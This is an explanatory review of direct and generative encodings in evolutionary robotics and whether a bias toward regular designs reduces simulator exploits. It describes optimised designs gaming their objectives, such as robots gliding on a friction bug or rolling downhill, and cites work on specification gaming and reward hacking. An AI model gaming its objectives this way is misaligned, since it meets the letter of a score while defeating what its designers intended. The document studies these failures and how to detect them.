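# Direct and generative encodings in artificial evolution, and whether a bias toward regular designs reduces simulator exploits

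## What an encoding is and what counts as a simulator exploit

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Engineers use these algorithms to design robots, antennas, lenses and neural networks, and researchers in artificial life use them to study evolution. Much of the testing happens in simulation, because simulated trials need few resources and often run faster than real time.

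Every simulator has errors, and a search that rewards high scores will sometimes settle on a design whose score depends on one of them. Every evolutionary algorithm needs an encoding, a rule for turning a stored genome into a design, and some encodings produce symmetric and repetitive designs far more often than others. It is an open question whether these encodings produce fewer designs that exploit simulator errors, change the form of the exploits, or only make them harder to notice.

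### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an experimenter wants a four-legged robot to walk. A program starts with, say, 100 random genomes (also called genotypes), each a short list of numbers. From each genome it builds a phenotype, here a controller that sets how every joint swings. It then puts the robot on simulated ground, runs ten seconds of physics and records how far the robot got. That distance is the score, and the rule that computes it is the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains the term with a very similar robot, scored by how far it walks before it falls.

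The program then keeps the twenty genomes whose robots travelled farthest as parents and discards the rest (selection). It refills the population with copies of the parents in which a few numbers have changed at random (mutation), sometimes after splicing two parents together (crossover). The new hundred genomes go through the same steps. After hundreds of generations, the best robot usually travels much farther than any in the first batch.

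Nobody watches the robots while this goes on. A design leaves more copies if its distance is larger, and nothing else about it counts.

Mutation changes the genome, but fitness is measured on the phenotype that the encoding produces from it. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (2022) defines an encoding as a function E: X → Y from genotypes to phenotypes, and a fitness function f: Y → ℝ assigns each phenotype a number, so a genome x has fitness f(E(x)). If an experimenter changes E but keeps the simulator and scoring rule the same, the same good designs may still exist, but a different set of them lies one mutation away from any given parent.

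### Direct and generative encodings

Suppose a four-legged robot has three joints per leg, and each joint needs two numbers, one for how far it swings and one for when in the cycle it swings. That makes 24 numbers. In a direct encoding, the genome is those 24 numbers, and a mutation to one number changes one joint of one leg.

A generative encoding could describe the same kind of robot with seven numbers. Six describe a single leg, and the seventh gives the delay between one leg and the next. The building rule reads the six leg numbers four times, once for each leg, so a mutation to one of them alters the same joint on every leg. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* (Clune, 2010) gives a similar example for the body, in which one mutation lengthens all the legs in proportion.

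Definitions differ slightly. *Simple Genetic Operators* calls an encoding direct only when E is the identity function, so that genotype and phenotype are the same object. Tarapore and Mouret (2014), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, call an encoding direct if it uses each gene at most once, and generative if a single gene sets many traits. Reuse is the more practical test. If a genome stores joint angles as whole numbers that the program rescales before use, E is not the identity, but hardly anyone would call the encoding generative. Other authors call generative encodings "indirect" or "developmental."

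In the seven-number genome, the experimenter has decided in advance that all four legs share a pattern. The textbook chapter *Indirect encodings* describes this manual shortcut for four-legged robots and contrasts it with encodings that let the search discover which symmetries and repetitions are useful. L-systems (sets of rewriting rules) and CPPNs (small networks of mathematical functions) are encodings of the second kind.

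If each number can take ten values, the direct genome has 10²⁴ possible settings and the generative one has 10⁷, so the generative encoding leaves far fewer genomes to search. But nearly all of the 10²⁴ robots have no seven-number genome, so a search using the generative encoding can never build them.

### Regularity, regularity bias and modularity

Regularity is the extent to which a design can be described with less information than a list of its parts. Lipson, in *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, proposes to measure it as the inverse of the design's description length, or of its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the design. Repetition, symmetry, and smoothness all shorten the description, so a design can be regular without repeating parts. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly,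 so measuring regularity in practice requires a stand-in, such as the size of a compressed file.

A regularity bias is a property of the encoding, present before any selection takes place. One can observe it by building designs from random genomes and checking how regular they are. For example, if each number can take ten values, the chance that all four legs move identically and in step is one in 10¹⁸ under the direct encoding, because three legs must each match the first in six numbers. Under the seven-number encoding, the chance is one in ten, because only the delay has to be zero.

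An encoding's bias toward regularity differs from both regularity produced by selection and an inability to express irregular designs. If robots with matching legs travel farther, selection may well produce matching legs under a direct encoding too, so a symmetric winner is no evidence about the encoding that produced it. The seven-number genome cannot express a robot with one limping leg at all. A more flexible generative encoding can, but its bias makes such exceptions harder to encode. Helms and Clune (2017) note in *Improving HybrID* that generative encodings typically need a more complex genome to produce a more irregular pattern.

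A design is modular if it is divided into parts that are densely connected internally and only sparsely connected to each other. Modularity is distinct from regularity, but Lipson complains that the literature conflates them through the notion of reuse. In his examples, a car's engine and carburettor are modules because each one's function is localized within it, but the car has only one of each, so neither repeats. The car's hood is smooth and therefore regular, but contains no modules. Clune similarly notes that a unicycle's one wheel is a module, and that a car's four wheels add regularity.

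Modularity and regularity can conflict. Modularity reduces coupling, so an engineer can replace the carburettor without changing the rest of the engine. Regularity comes from reuse, which increases coupling because a change to a shared description affects every part built from it. Findings about modular designs therefore can't be assumed to hold for regular ones.

### Simulator exploits and fitness loopholes

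A simulator exploit is a design that scores well because of an error in the simulation and would lose that score under correct physics. Suppose, for example, that the walking robot's simulator has a bug that applies friction only on every second time step. A robot that shuffles its feet at exactly that rate gets grip on each backward push and none on the return, so it glides across the floor with its legs barely moving. With correct friction, the return stroke would drag the body back as far as the push had moved it forward, and the robot would end up where it started.

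A fitness loophole is a design that scores well in correct physics but does not do what the experimenter wanted. Suppose an experimenter wants a robot that walks, but scores designs by distance travelled in an accurate simulation where the ground slopes down by two degrees. A robot that tucks in its legs and rolls will travel far and score well. A real robot would roll just as well on a real slope.

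A single publication often uses one name for exploiting a misspecified objective and exploiting a simulator bug. Lehman and colleagues have separate headings for them, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", but they refer to exploits and cheats under both, and they include under the first a case caused by a fault in a physical model of carbon atoms. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This describes rolling downhill well, but the same DeepMind article also counts exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists the two as separate categories of what it calls reward hacking. Counts of "exploits" from different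 sources may therefore measure quite different things.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning, distinguishes flawed rewards, which generally have to be replaced, from glitches in the environment, which have to be repaired. It also calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the environment jointly specify the task. This seems right. For example, a robot might win by using a motor more powerful than any manufacturer could make, because the simulator puts no upper limit on motor force. If the experimenter meant to simulate a particular motor, the missing limit is an error in the simulator. If the choice of motor was open, the physics is correct and the experimenter forgot to require a motor that could exist. Anyone who counts exploits needs a rule for such cases, preferably chosen before counting.

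Neither term is a synonym for the reality gap, the difference between a design's performance in simulation and in hardware. (*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reserves "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and uses "performance gap" for the difference in a controller's results.) A large gap need not involve an exploit, which is the narrower case where a design scored highly because of an error in the simulator. For example, real motors weaken as the battery voltage drops, and simulators seldom model batteries, so a gait may be slower on the real machine even if its high score didn't depend on that error.

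A loophole in the success criterion may leave no gap between simulation and hardware. The rolling robot passes the hardware test if that test also measures distance on a slope. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a different check for each kind of fault. If the simulated dynamics are suspect, engineers should replay identical commands in simulation and on hardware and compare the responses. If the success criterion is suspect, they should compare what the program counted as success with what physically happened. The first check would catch the gliding robot, but catching the rolling robot would require the second, done by someone who knows the robot was supposed to walk.

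An encoding could easily affect one problem and not the other. A bias toward symmetry would hardly discourage rolling, which suits a compact, symmetric posture, but it might discourage an exploit that depended on one foot twitching out of time with the other three. Pooling the figures for the two problems could hide an effect on either.

### An encoding as an unwritten specification

An encoding contains no information about the simulator's bugs, but people expect it to matter, usually because fitness functions are incomplete. Lehman and colleagues observe that fitness functions often omit knowledge that experts hold implicitly, because experts find some solutions too ridiculous to think of excluding. For example, an experimenter might reward distance without also requiring that the design look like something an engineer would build.

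An encoding can supply some of the preferences that the scoring leaves out. If it almost never builds lopsided robots, they are almost never scored, which has much the same effect as penalizing them. Clune says experimenters can deliberately inject their own preferences this way, because how they lay out a problem for the encoding he studied influences the kind of solution they get. More often, the effect is unintended. Lipson remarks that engineers go to great lengths to state design goals without hinting at a solution. The more neutral the stated goal is, the more the search and its encoding determine which solution emerges.

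In effect, a bias toward regular designs specifies what a design should look like. It works against irregular designs, including those that don't exploit the simulator, and does nothing to prevent regular exploits. For example, the seven-number genome can easily encode the gliding robot, whose four feet shuffle in perfect unison.

### Three testable claims

The first possible answer is that a regularity bias makes simulator exploits rarer. This claim can be tested if "rarer" means that a smaller share of successful runs end in an exploit, where a successful run is one whose best design reaches some fixed score. Counting exploits alone can mislead, because the count also depends on how many runs succeed. If 60 of 100 runs with a direct encoding succeed and 15 of those are exploits, while 90 of 100 runs with a generative encoding succeed and 18 of those are exploits, the generative encoding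 has produced more exploits in total but a smaller share, 20 per cent against 25. An encoding can also produce few exploits simply because it rarely succeeds. A fair test also uses the same simulator, fitness function and number of trials for both encodings.

The second answer is that the share of exploits is similar under both encodings, but the kind differs. For instance, a generative encoding might produce whole-body vibration where the direct encoding tends to produce abnormal behavior in a single joint. Testing this requires sorting the exploits into categories. Ideally, the categories are fixed beforehand and the person sorting doesn't know which encoding produced which design.

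The third answer is that a bias toward regular designs hides exploits, so people or routine checks miss more of them. For example, a symmetric robot with a rhythmic gait may look right even when it relies on an exploit. Testing this claim means measuring the share of exploits that inspection misses, which requires an independent way to find them, such as a more accurate simulator or a physical build.

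More than one of these claims could be true, since exploits could be both rarer and better hidden. But the first and third can produce the same published record. Suppose that 20 in every 100 successful runs are exploits under either encoding, and that reviewers catch 16 of the 20 when the design is irregular but only 8 when it is regular. The reported rates are then 16 per cent and 8 per cent, so the generative encoding appears to have halved the exploit rate when it has only changed how many exploits the reviewers noticed. To tell the two claims apart, someone has to retest every winning design, including the ones that looked fine.

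## How direct and generative encodings build a design

Encodings differ in where their regularity comes from and in how hard it is to produce an exception, such as one leg that is longer than the others. This difficulty matters because an exploit may depend on a single odd part.

### A direct encoding: five numbers for every cell

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of voxels, small cubes of a single material. Each robot fits inside a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two of the four materials act as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20 per cent in steady cycles of opposite phase. The other two are passive, one soft and one stiff.

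The direct genome in this study stores five values for each cell. The first is 0 or 1 and determines whether the cell holds a voxel. The other four are scores, one per material, and the material with the highest score fills the cell. A cell with the values 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 holds a voxel of the second material. With 1,000 cells and five values each, the genome has 5,000 genes, and no gene affects more than one cell.

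Many mutations have no effect on the design. If the third material's score in that cell rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the second material still has the highest score, so the cell doesn't change. If it rises to 0.95, the cell changes material and the other 999 cells stay the same. If the first value is 0, the four scores have no effect until a later mutation switches the cell on.

This building rule does not favour regular bodies. If a random genome fills each cell with probability one half, and the four materials are equally likely, two given cells match with probability 1/4 + 4 × 1/64 = 5/16. Perfect left-right symmetry requires all 500 mirrored pairs to match, which happens in fewer than one in 10²⁵² random genomes.

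Selection can still favour symmetry, but it has to build it voxel by voxel. A solid 3 × 3 × 3 block of muscle needs the right material in 27 places. Cheney and colleagues point out that neighbouring voxels of the same material expand together and so act like a muscle, while a voxel surrounded by other materials often works against its neighbours. The first few correct mutations may therefore improve fitness little or not at all, and selection may not preserve them until the rest occur.

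A direct encoding can easily produce exceptions to a regular design. Removing one voxel from a solid cube, whether from a corner or the middle, takes a change to only one gene.

The genome also grows with the detail of the design. On a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells, the same scheme needs 40,000 values.

### The graph genome: describing a limb once

A genome can store one description of a limb and a list of places to attach copies, instead of describing each limb separately. Sims (1994) evolved virtual creatures this way in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, defining similar parts and their neural control circuits once and then copying them. The genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes linked by one-way connections, and the creature is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints.

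Each node describes one kind of block. It stores the block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, and the joint's limits. It also stores a recursive limit, the number of blocks the node may produce when the graph loops back to it. Each connection stores the child block's attachment point, angle and scale, and whether to mirror the block. If a connection is flagged as terminal-only, the program ignores it until the recursive limit is reached.

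Consider a graph with two nodes, Body and Leg. Body has a recursive limit of 3 and four connections:

- one back to Body, attached at the rear, at 80 per cent scale;
- one to Leg, attached on the left side;
- one to Leg, attached on the right side and mirrored;
- one to Leg, attached at the rear, with the terminal-only flag.

The program starts at Body, the root node, and makes the first body block. It attaches a left leg and a mirrored right leg. Then it follows the connection from Body back to Body and attaches a second body block at 80 per cent of the size of the first, with two legs of its own. A third block follows at 64 per cent, again with two legs. Three blocks reach the recursive limit, so the loop stops and the terminal-only connection adds one more copy of Leg as a tail. Two nodes and four connections have produced ten parts: three body blocks, six legs and a tail.

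A mutation that lengthens the Leg node lengthens all six legs and the tail. Raising the recursive limit from 3 to 4 adds a segment with two legs. Of the six elements in this genome, only the tail connection affects the placement of a single part, so most mutations change several parts at once.

This reuse also biases the encoding toward regular designs. Evolution starts from random nodes and connections. In a two-node graph, a connection with a randomly chosen target points back to its own node half the time, and each such loop produces a chain of similar parts if the recursive limit is greater than one.

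The amount of symmetry depends on what information the body parts share in the genome. In the example, the left and right legs have the same shape because they come from one node, but each connection stores its own attachment point. A mutation to the left connection's attachment point moves all three left legs forward and leaves the right legs in place. The creature loses its left-right symmetry but keeps its front-to-back repetition.

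The terminal-only flag makes it easy to encode exceptions at the end of a chain, such as tails and hands. Lengthening only the middle segment's left leg is harder. The program applies the same connections on every pass through Body, so the middle segment needs its own node. One solution uses two body nodes that point at each other, one for the first and third segments and the other for the second, plus a separate node for the long leg. That takes four nodes and seven connections, up from two nodes and four connections.

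Mutation is unlikely to assemble this all at once. It adds nodes with random contents, and the program immediately deletes a new node unless a connection points to it. Mating can take fewer steps. In grafting, the program copies one parent, redirects one of its connections to a node in the other parent, and adds that node and its descendants to the child. If the parents are close relatives, the child may end up with two slightly different versions of the same leg.

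#### Copied circuits

Each node also contains a small control circuit of sensors, neurons and effectors. The sensors detect joint angle, contact or light, and the effectors apply force at the joint. When the program copies a leg, it copies the circuit too. One evolved swimmer paddles with four similar flippers, and much of its control system is copied from one description.

Copies of a circuit can behave differently. Suppose the leg circuit adds a contact sensor's signal to a steady oscillation. The sensor gives 1 when the foot touches something and −1 when it doesn't, so a leg on the ground and a leg in the air receive different forces from identical wiring. A part's circuit can also receive signals from its parent or child parts, and a separate group of neurons, which the program copies only once, can coordinate the whole body. A regular body with regular wiring can therefore move irregularly,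 so a count of repeated parts is weak evidence of whether an exploit depends on repeated movement.

### L-systems: rewriting a string into a body

An L-system grows a design by rewriting text. The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced these systems to model the development of multicellular organisms, and Hornby and Pollack (2001), in *Evolving L-Systems To Generate Virtual Creatures*, used them as genomes. An L-system has a starting string and a set of rules. In each round, the program simultaneously replaces every symbol that has a rule. After the last round, it reads the string as building instructions.

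Here is a small L-system with the starting string S and two rules:

- S becomes F L S
- L becomes [+F][−F]

The builder reads F as "add a bar and move to its end", + as "turn left" and − as "turn right". An opening bracket stores the current position and direction, and a closing bracket restores them. The builder ignores any S or L that remains.

| Round | String | Finished parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | none |
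| 1 | F L S | one spine bar |
| 2 | F [+F][−F] F L S | two spine bars, one pair of legs |
| 3 | F [+F][−F] F [+F][−F] F L S | three spine bars, two pairs of legs |

If we change the second rule so that L becomes [+FF][−FF], the string after three rounds is F [+FF][−FF] F [+FF][−FF] F L S, and all four legs are two bars long. Ten rounds would give nine pairs of legs, all changed by the same edit.

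Repetition comes from applying one rule in many places. Left-right symmetry also requires the two halves of the leg rule to mirror each other, and these are separate pieces of text. If a mutation changes only one half, so that L becomes [+FF][−F], every pair of legs becomes lopsided in the same way.

The genome needs a new symbol to give only the first pair a long left leg. The starting string could be F M S, with a rule that M becomes [+FF][−F]. After two rounds the result is F [+FF][−F] F [+F][−F] F L S, where the first pair is uneven and the second is normal. An exception further along the body requires the rewriting process to keep count. Parametric L-systems do this by attaching numbers to symbols and conditions to rules. If S(1) replaces S, and S(n) becomes F M S(n+1) when n is 2 and F L S(n+1) otherwise, the uneven pair appears only on the second segment.

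The effects of some rules compound with each round of rewriting. In a common example for drawing plants, F becomes F[+F]F[−F]F, so each F turns into five, and three rounds turn one F into 125. Deleting a single F from the rule leaves four copies per round and a final count of 64, which removes almost half the plant. Clune says that a slight change to a rule can alter the design drastically, which makes it hard for evolution to improve a design in small steps. He also considers rewriting systems prone to overly repetitive structures, because the program usually rewrites a given symbol the same way every time.

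That second criticism applies less to parametric systems with conditional rules, though evolution still has to find the right condition to produce the exception.

### CPPNs: a formula for every position

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) encodes a design without a growth process. In an insect embryo, chemical gradients mark the main axes of the body, and a cell's position along them influences what the cell becomes. Some generative encodings simulate such gradients with artificial genes and proteins, but Clune notes that the simulation takes a lot of computation and that evolution must first discover how to make gradients. Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, proposed giving the genome the coordinates directly. The genome is a function of position, and the builder evaluates it once for each place in the design.

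In Cheney and colleagues' version for soft robots, the CPPN has four inputs: a cell's x, y and z coordinates and its distance from the centre. One output sets whether the cell holds a voxel, and the highest of four others sets the material, as in the direct genome. The builder runs the same network 1,000 times, once per cell. If the result has several disconnected pieces, the builder keeps only the most central one.

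A CPPN looks like a neural network, but its nodes apply different mathematical functions. Cheney and colleagues used sine, sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian (a bell curve) and linear functions. Each node multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and applies its function to the sum.

#### Forced symmetry and how to break it

Take a CPPN whose output is a single Gaussian of the left-right coordinate:

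g(x) = e^(−x²)

The output is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 at both the left edge (x = −1) and the right edge (x = 1), because squaring x removes its sign. If the builder places a voxel wherever the output exceeds 0.3, it places one at both edges.

Adding more nodes after the Gaussian does not break the symmetry. A node that receives only g(x) gets the same number on both sides, so whatever it computes will be the same on both sides too. Breaking the symmetry requires a connection that brings in x by another route. Suppose a mutation adds a direct connection with weight 0.2:

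h(x) = e^(−x²) + 0.2x

Now the output is 0.57 at the right edge and 0.17 at the left. The voxels at the left edge disappear and those at the right edge remain.

On a 10 × 10 × 10 grid with its outer cells at −1 and 1, the one new connection removes all 100 voxels of the left face, not just one. The formula ignores y and z, so the exception is itself a regular pattern.

Smaller exceptions require more nodes. The network can remove a single corner voxel with one extra node, a steep sigmoid of x + y + z. That sum is 3 at one corner and at most 2.78 anywhere else, so a suitable threshold can isolate the corner. An interior voxel has neighbours on all sides, so isolating it takes more nodes. One way is to add three narrow Gaussians, each peaking at the right position along one axis, and a sigmoid that responds only where all three peaks meet. The direct encoding can remove either voxel by changing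 one gene.

#### Repetition and variation

Sine functions produce repetition. If the head-to-tail coordinate y runs from −1 to 1, sin(4πy) has four equal peaks, which the builder can turn into four body segments. Adding 0.5y changes the values at those peaks to about 0.56, 0.81, 1.06 and 1.31, so the segments get larger from one end of the body to the other. Stanley also describes feeding a symmetric function into a periodic one, which gives two sets of segments that mirror each other. In each case, a few nodes control a pattern that runs through the whole body.

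The choice of inputs also affects which shapes are easy to encode. Any function of distance from the centre alone has the same value in every direction, so supplying distance as an input makes round shapes easy to encode. Stanley presents the option to add such inputs as an advantage because users can steer the kinds of patterns that appear. The CPPN encoding therefore has no single regularity bias. Two studies can use the same kind of network, but with different inputs or functions that bias their encodings toward different shapes.

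The same CPPN can fill a grid of 5, 10 or 20 cells per side without a larger genome, because the builder only has to evaluate the formula at more points.

### NEAT: starting small and adding nodes

Evolving a CPPN requires an algorithm that can change the network's structure as well as its weights. Most work with CPPNs uses NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen originally developed to evolve ordinary neural networks.

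NEAT starts with a population of minimal networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs with random weights. With a sigmoid at each output, such a CPPN can only express broad gradients. For example, it might fill one side of a slanted plane with soft material and the other with muscle. Mutations have to add nodes before the network can express finer patterns.

When a mutation adds a node to a CPPN, the program gives it a random function from the permitted set. A Gaussian may introduce symmetry, a sine may introduce repetition, and a sigmoid may introduce a boundary. Mutations also add connections and adjust weights.

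Crossover is difficult when networks grow, because two parents may have different numbers of nodes in different places. When a new part of a network first appears, NEAT assigns its gene a number, which offspring inherit. To cross two networks, the program matches genes that have the same number and therefore a common origin.

A second problem is that a new node often makes a network worse before later mutations adjust its weights. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their own species. For CPPNs, similarity also depends on how many of their functions differ. A network that has just acquired an unusual node gets some time to improve before it has to compete with the best networks in the whole population.

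*Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities* (Gauci and Stanley, 2007) gives typical settings: each offspring had a 3 per cent chance of gaining a node and a 10 per cent chance of gaining a connection, and each of its connections had an 80 per cent chance of a weight change. Over a 300-generation run, a lineage that mutated at every step would gain about nine nodes, and selection would discard some of them. An exception that needs four extra nodes would take up a large share of those gained.

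NEAT's search order therefore adds to the CPPN's bias, because broad patterns come first and exceptions are kept only if they help a design that already works. A comparison between NEAT with CPPNs and an ordinary genetic algorithm with a direct genome changes both the encoding and the search algorithm. Cheney and colleagues' comparison has this limitation, since their direct encoding came from a standard software library, and they credit part of the CPPN's success to the fact that NEAT starts with simple networks.

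### HyperNEAT: a formula for every connection

HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to build a neural network. The experimenter places the neurons at fixed positions, for example on a flat grid. For each possible connection, the builder gives the CPPN the coordinates of the neuron where it starts and the neuron where it ends. The output sets the weight of the connection:

w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Gauci and Stanley drop a connection if the output's magnitude is 0.2 or less. They rescale larger outputs to weights with magnitudes up to 3, keeping the sign. Without a threshold, nearly every neuron would connect to every other, and many of those connections would be very weak.

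#### A network with three sensors and three motors

Suppose a robot has three sensors in a row at x = −1, 0 and 1, and three motors in a parallel row at the same x positions. Let the CPPN be one Gaussian of the difference between the two positions:

CPPN = e^(−(x₁ − x₂)²)

For a sensor and the motor directly opposite, the difference is 0 and the output is 1. For neighbours, the difference is 1 and the output is 0.37. For opposite ends of the rows, the difference is 2 and the output is 0.02, which is below the threshold. If the rescaling runs in a straight line from 0 at the threshold to 3 at an output of 1, the weights are:

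| | Motor at −1 | Motor at 0 | Motor at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at −1 | 3.00 | 0.63 | none |
| Sensor at 0 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| Sensor at 1 | none | 0.63 | 3.00 |

The CPPN needs three connections of its own: one from x₁ to the Gaussian, one from x₂ to the Gaussian, and one from the Gaussian to the output. These three connections set all nine entries, and they would set all 10,000 entries if there were 100 sensors and 100 motors.

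A small mutation can remove a whole group of connections. If the weight between the Gaussian and the output falls from 1 to 0.5, the output for neighbours drops from 0.37 to 0.18, which is below the threshold, so all four connections between neighbours disappear.

A mutation can make the network lopsided by adding a direct connection from x₁ to the output with weight 0.2. The output for the connection from the right-hand sensor to the middle motor rises to 0.57, which gives that connection a weight of 1.38. The output for the connection from the left-hand sensor to the middle motor falls to 0.17, and that connection disappears. As in the soft robot, the change is broad, because the new term shifts the output for all six of the nine pairs that start at either end sensor. Changing only one weight in the middle of a large network requires adding far more. It takes four narrow Gaussians, one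 per coordinate, and a sigmoid to combine them, following the same construction as for a single interior voxel.

#### How large the saving can be

Gauci and Stanley tested HyperNEAT on a simple visual task. The network received an image of two squares on an 11 × 11 grid of sensors and had to mark the centre of the larger one on an 11 × 11 grid of outputs. There are 121 × 121 = 14,641 possible connections between the grids. Their control, a direct encoding of the same network, stores a separate weight for each connection.

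The CPPNs that solved the task well had 24 connections on average, and the networks they produced had an average of 12,827, so the genome was about 534 times smaller than the network. The builder could also use the same CPPN, without further evolution, for a 55 × 55 grid, which has 9,150,625 possible connections. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) added a food-gathering task to the visual one.

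The 534-fold saving depends on a pattern in the wiring: a CPPN that reproduced 12,827 unrelated weights would have to be enormous.

#### The layout of the neurons

In HyperNEAT, the regularities that are easiest to produce depend on where the experimenter puts the neurons. Gauci and Stanley tried giving the CPPN two additional inputs, the horizontal and vertical differences between the neurons' positions. These inputs nearly provide distance, so evolution doesn't have to find a CPPN that computes the differences from the separate coordinates, as the one in the three-sensor example does.

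For a simulated four-legged robot, Clune assigned each row of the grid to one leg. The first four sensors in a row reported the leg's three joint angles and whether its foot touched the ground. If the CPPN's output does not depend on the row coordinates, every leg has the same wiring. Some evolved robots moved all four legs together, and the rows of their networks looked alike. In others, three legs moved together while the fourth moved in the opposite phase, and the fourth leg's row had a different pattern of weights.

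This shows that HyperNEAT can evolve an exception as large as a whole leg. The odd leg was in the top row, at the edge of the grid, where a single sigmoid of the row coordinate can separate it from the others. A leg in a middle row would need a narrower function. How hard it is to evolve an exception therefore depends partly on which row the leg is assigned to, a choice unrelated to the robot's body.

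Clune also proposed HybrID, an algorithm that changes encodings partway through a run. HyperNEAT evolves the network first, then the program writes out every weight as a separate gene and continues with a direct encoding. After the switch, one mutation can correct one weight, but changing a pattern throughout the network takes many mutations. The early regularity lasts only as long as selection maintains it, so a late exploit that depends on a single weight becomes as easy to reach as under any direct encoding.

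### What an exception costs

For all four generative encodings, an exception at an end or an edge tends to take less to encode than one in the middle. The counts below are for the particular constructions in the small examples above, and a more efficient genome might sometimes give a lower count.

| Encoding | What the builder reuses | Regularities that are cheap | Cost of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
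| Direct voxel genome | Nothing | None | Usually one gene, anywhere in the body |
| Graph genome | Nodes, with their control circuits, and the connections in a loop | Repeated segments, matching limbs, chains that taper | One flagged connection at the end of a chain; two more nodes and three more connections for one leg in the middle |
| L-system | Rewriting rules | Repeated and nested branches | A new symbol and rule near the start; a counter and a conditional rule further along |
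| CPPN | One function, applied to every position | Symmetry, repetition, gradients, and round shapes if distance is an input | One connection for a lopsided body; one node for a corner voxel; about four nodes for an interior voxel |
| HyperNEAT | One function, applied to every pair of neurons | Local wiring, symmetry, the same wiring in every row | One connection for a lopsided network; about five nodes for a single weight in the middle |

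## What theory predicts about regular and irregular exploits

Whether reuse makes exploits rarer depends on whether an exploit requires changing every part or only one, and on how hard it is to encode a design that scores well without exploiting the simulator.

### Restriction and bias

An encoding restricts the search if no genome produces a certain design, and biases it if only rare genomes produce it. A large reward can make up for a low probability of finding a design, but not for a probability of zero. If one twitching hind leg would double a robot's distance, a biased search may find the twitch after enough generations, and selection will then keep it, but a search whose encoding can't produce the twitch will never find it.

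The seven-number genome for a four-legged robot is a restriction, and so is the genome for Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching stick figures grown from nine whole numbers. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) describes a building rule that derives three lines on the left from the same numbers as three lines on the right, with the horizontal direction reversed. The paper examines all 46,118,408 genomes within a fixed range of values, and every one gives a mirror-symmetric figure.

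CPPNs, L-systems and graph genomes bias evolution toward regular designs without excluding irregular ones, provided that the genome can grow. A graph genome can serve as a parts list, with a separate node for every block and no loops. An L-system can spell out the entire body in its starting string, leaving nothing for the rules to rewrite. On a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, a CPPN can pick out every cell individually with 30 narrow Gaussians, one for each position along each axis, and 1,000 sigmoids, one per cell.

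In practice, limits on genome size turn some of these biases into restrictions. With the mutation rates that Gauci and Stanley used, a lineage gains about nine nodes in 300 generations, so a run will never reach a CPPN with 1,030 nodes. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) give an exact example in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*. In their model, cubes with coded faces stick together to form a larger shape, and the genome lists the types of cube available. An L-shape made of n cubes needs n − 1 types, while a straight rod of n cubes needs only about n/2. A genome with room for five types can therefore build rods of up to nine cubes, but L-shapes of at most six.

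An experimenter can also restrict the possible designs by choosing the CPPN's inputs. A CPPN that receives only the distance from the centre can't produce a lopsided robot, however many nodes it has.

### Why random genomes tend to give simple designs

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, use the example of a monkey typing at random to explain why random mutations, once development has decoded them, should often produce regular forms. On a keyboard with M keys, the chance that the monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;` produce the 1,000-digit string 010101…, and the chance of typing them is 1/M²¹.

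Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned the idea into an approximate upper bound:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here x is an output, such as a body plan, and P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a genome, produces it. K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, usually based on how much a compression algorithm shortens the output. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the encoding but not on the design. The symbol ≲ means "at most, approximately". With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is at most about one in a thousand for a design of complexity 10 and about one in a billion for a design of complexity 30.

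The bound comes from describing each design x with a code based on its probability. Running every possible genome through the encoding gives the resulting designs and their probabilities, and the most probable designs get the shortest code words. The word for x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits, so a probable design always has a short description. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, which means that a design of high complexity can't be probable.

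This only works if the encoding itself takes little information to describe, since otherwise the description of x would have to include the encoding. This is the most important of five conditions. The encoding must also be nonlinear, have many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs, and not produce many pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression algorithm even though a short program generates them.

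Dingle and colleagues tested a map that fails the first condition. They multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each −1 or 1, and recorded only whether each number in the result was negative. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The bias toward simple outputs appeared when they built the matrix from one simple row, shifted one step further in each new row. A HyperNEAT experiment with randomly scattered neurons might also fail the condition, because the layout would contain more information than the CPPN.

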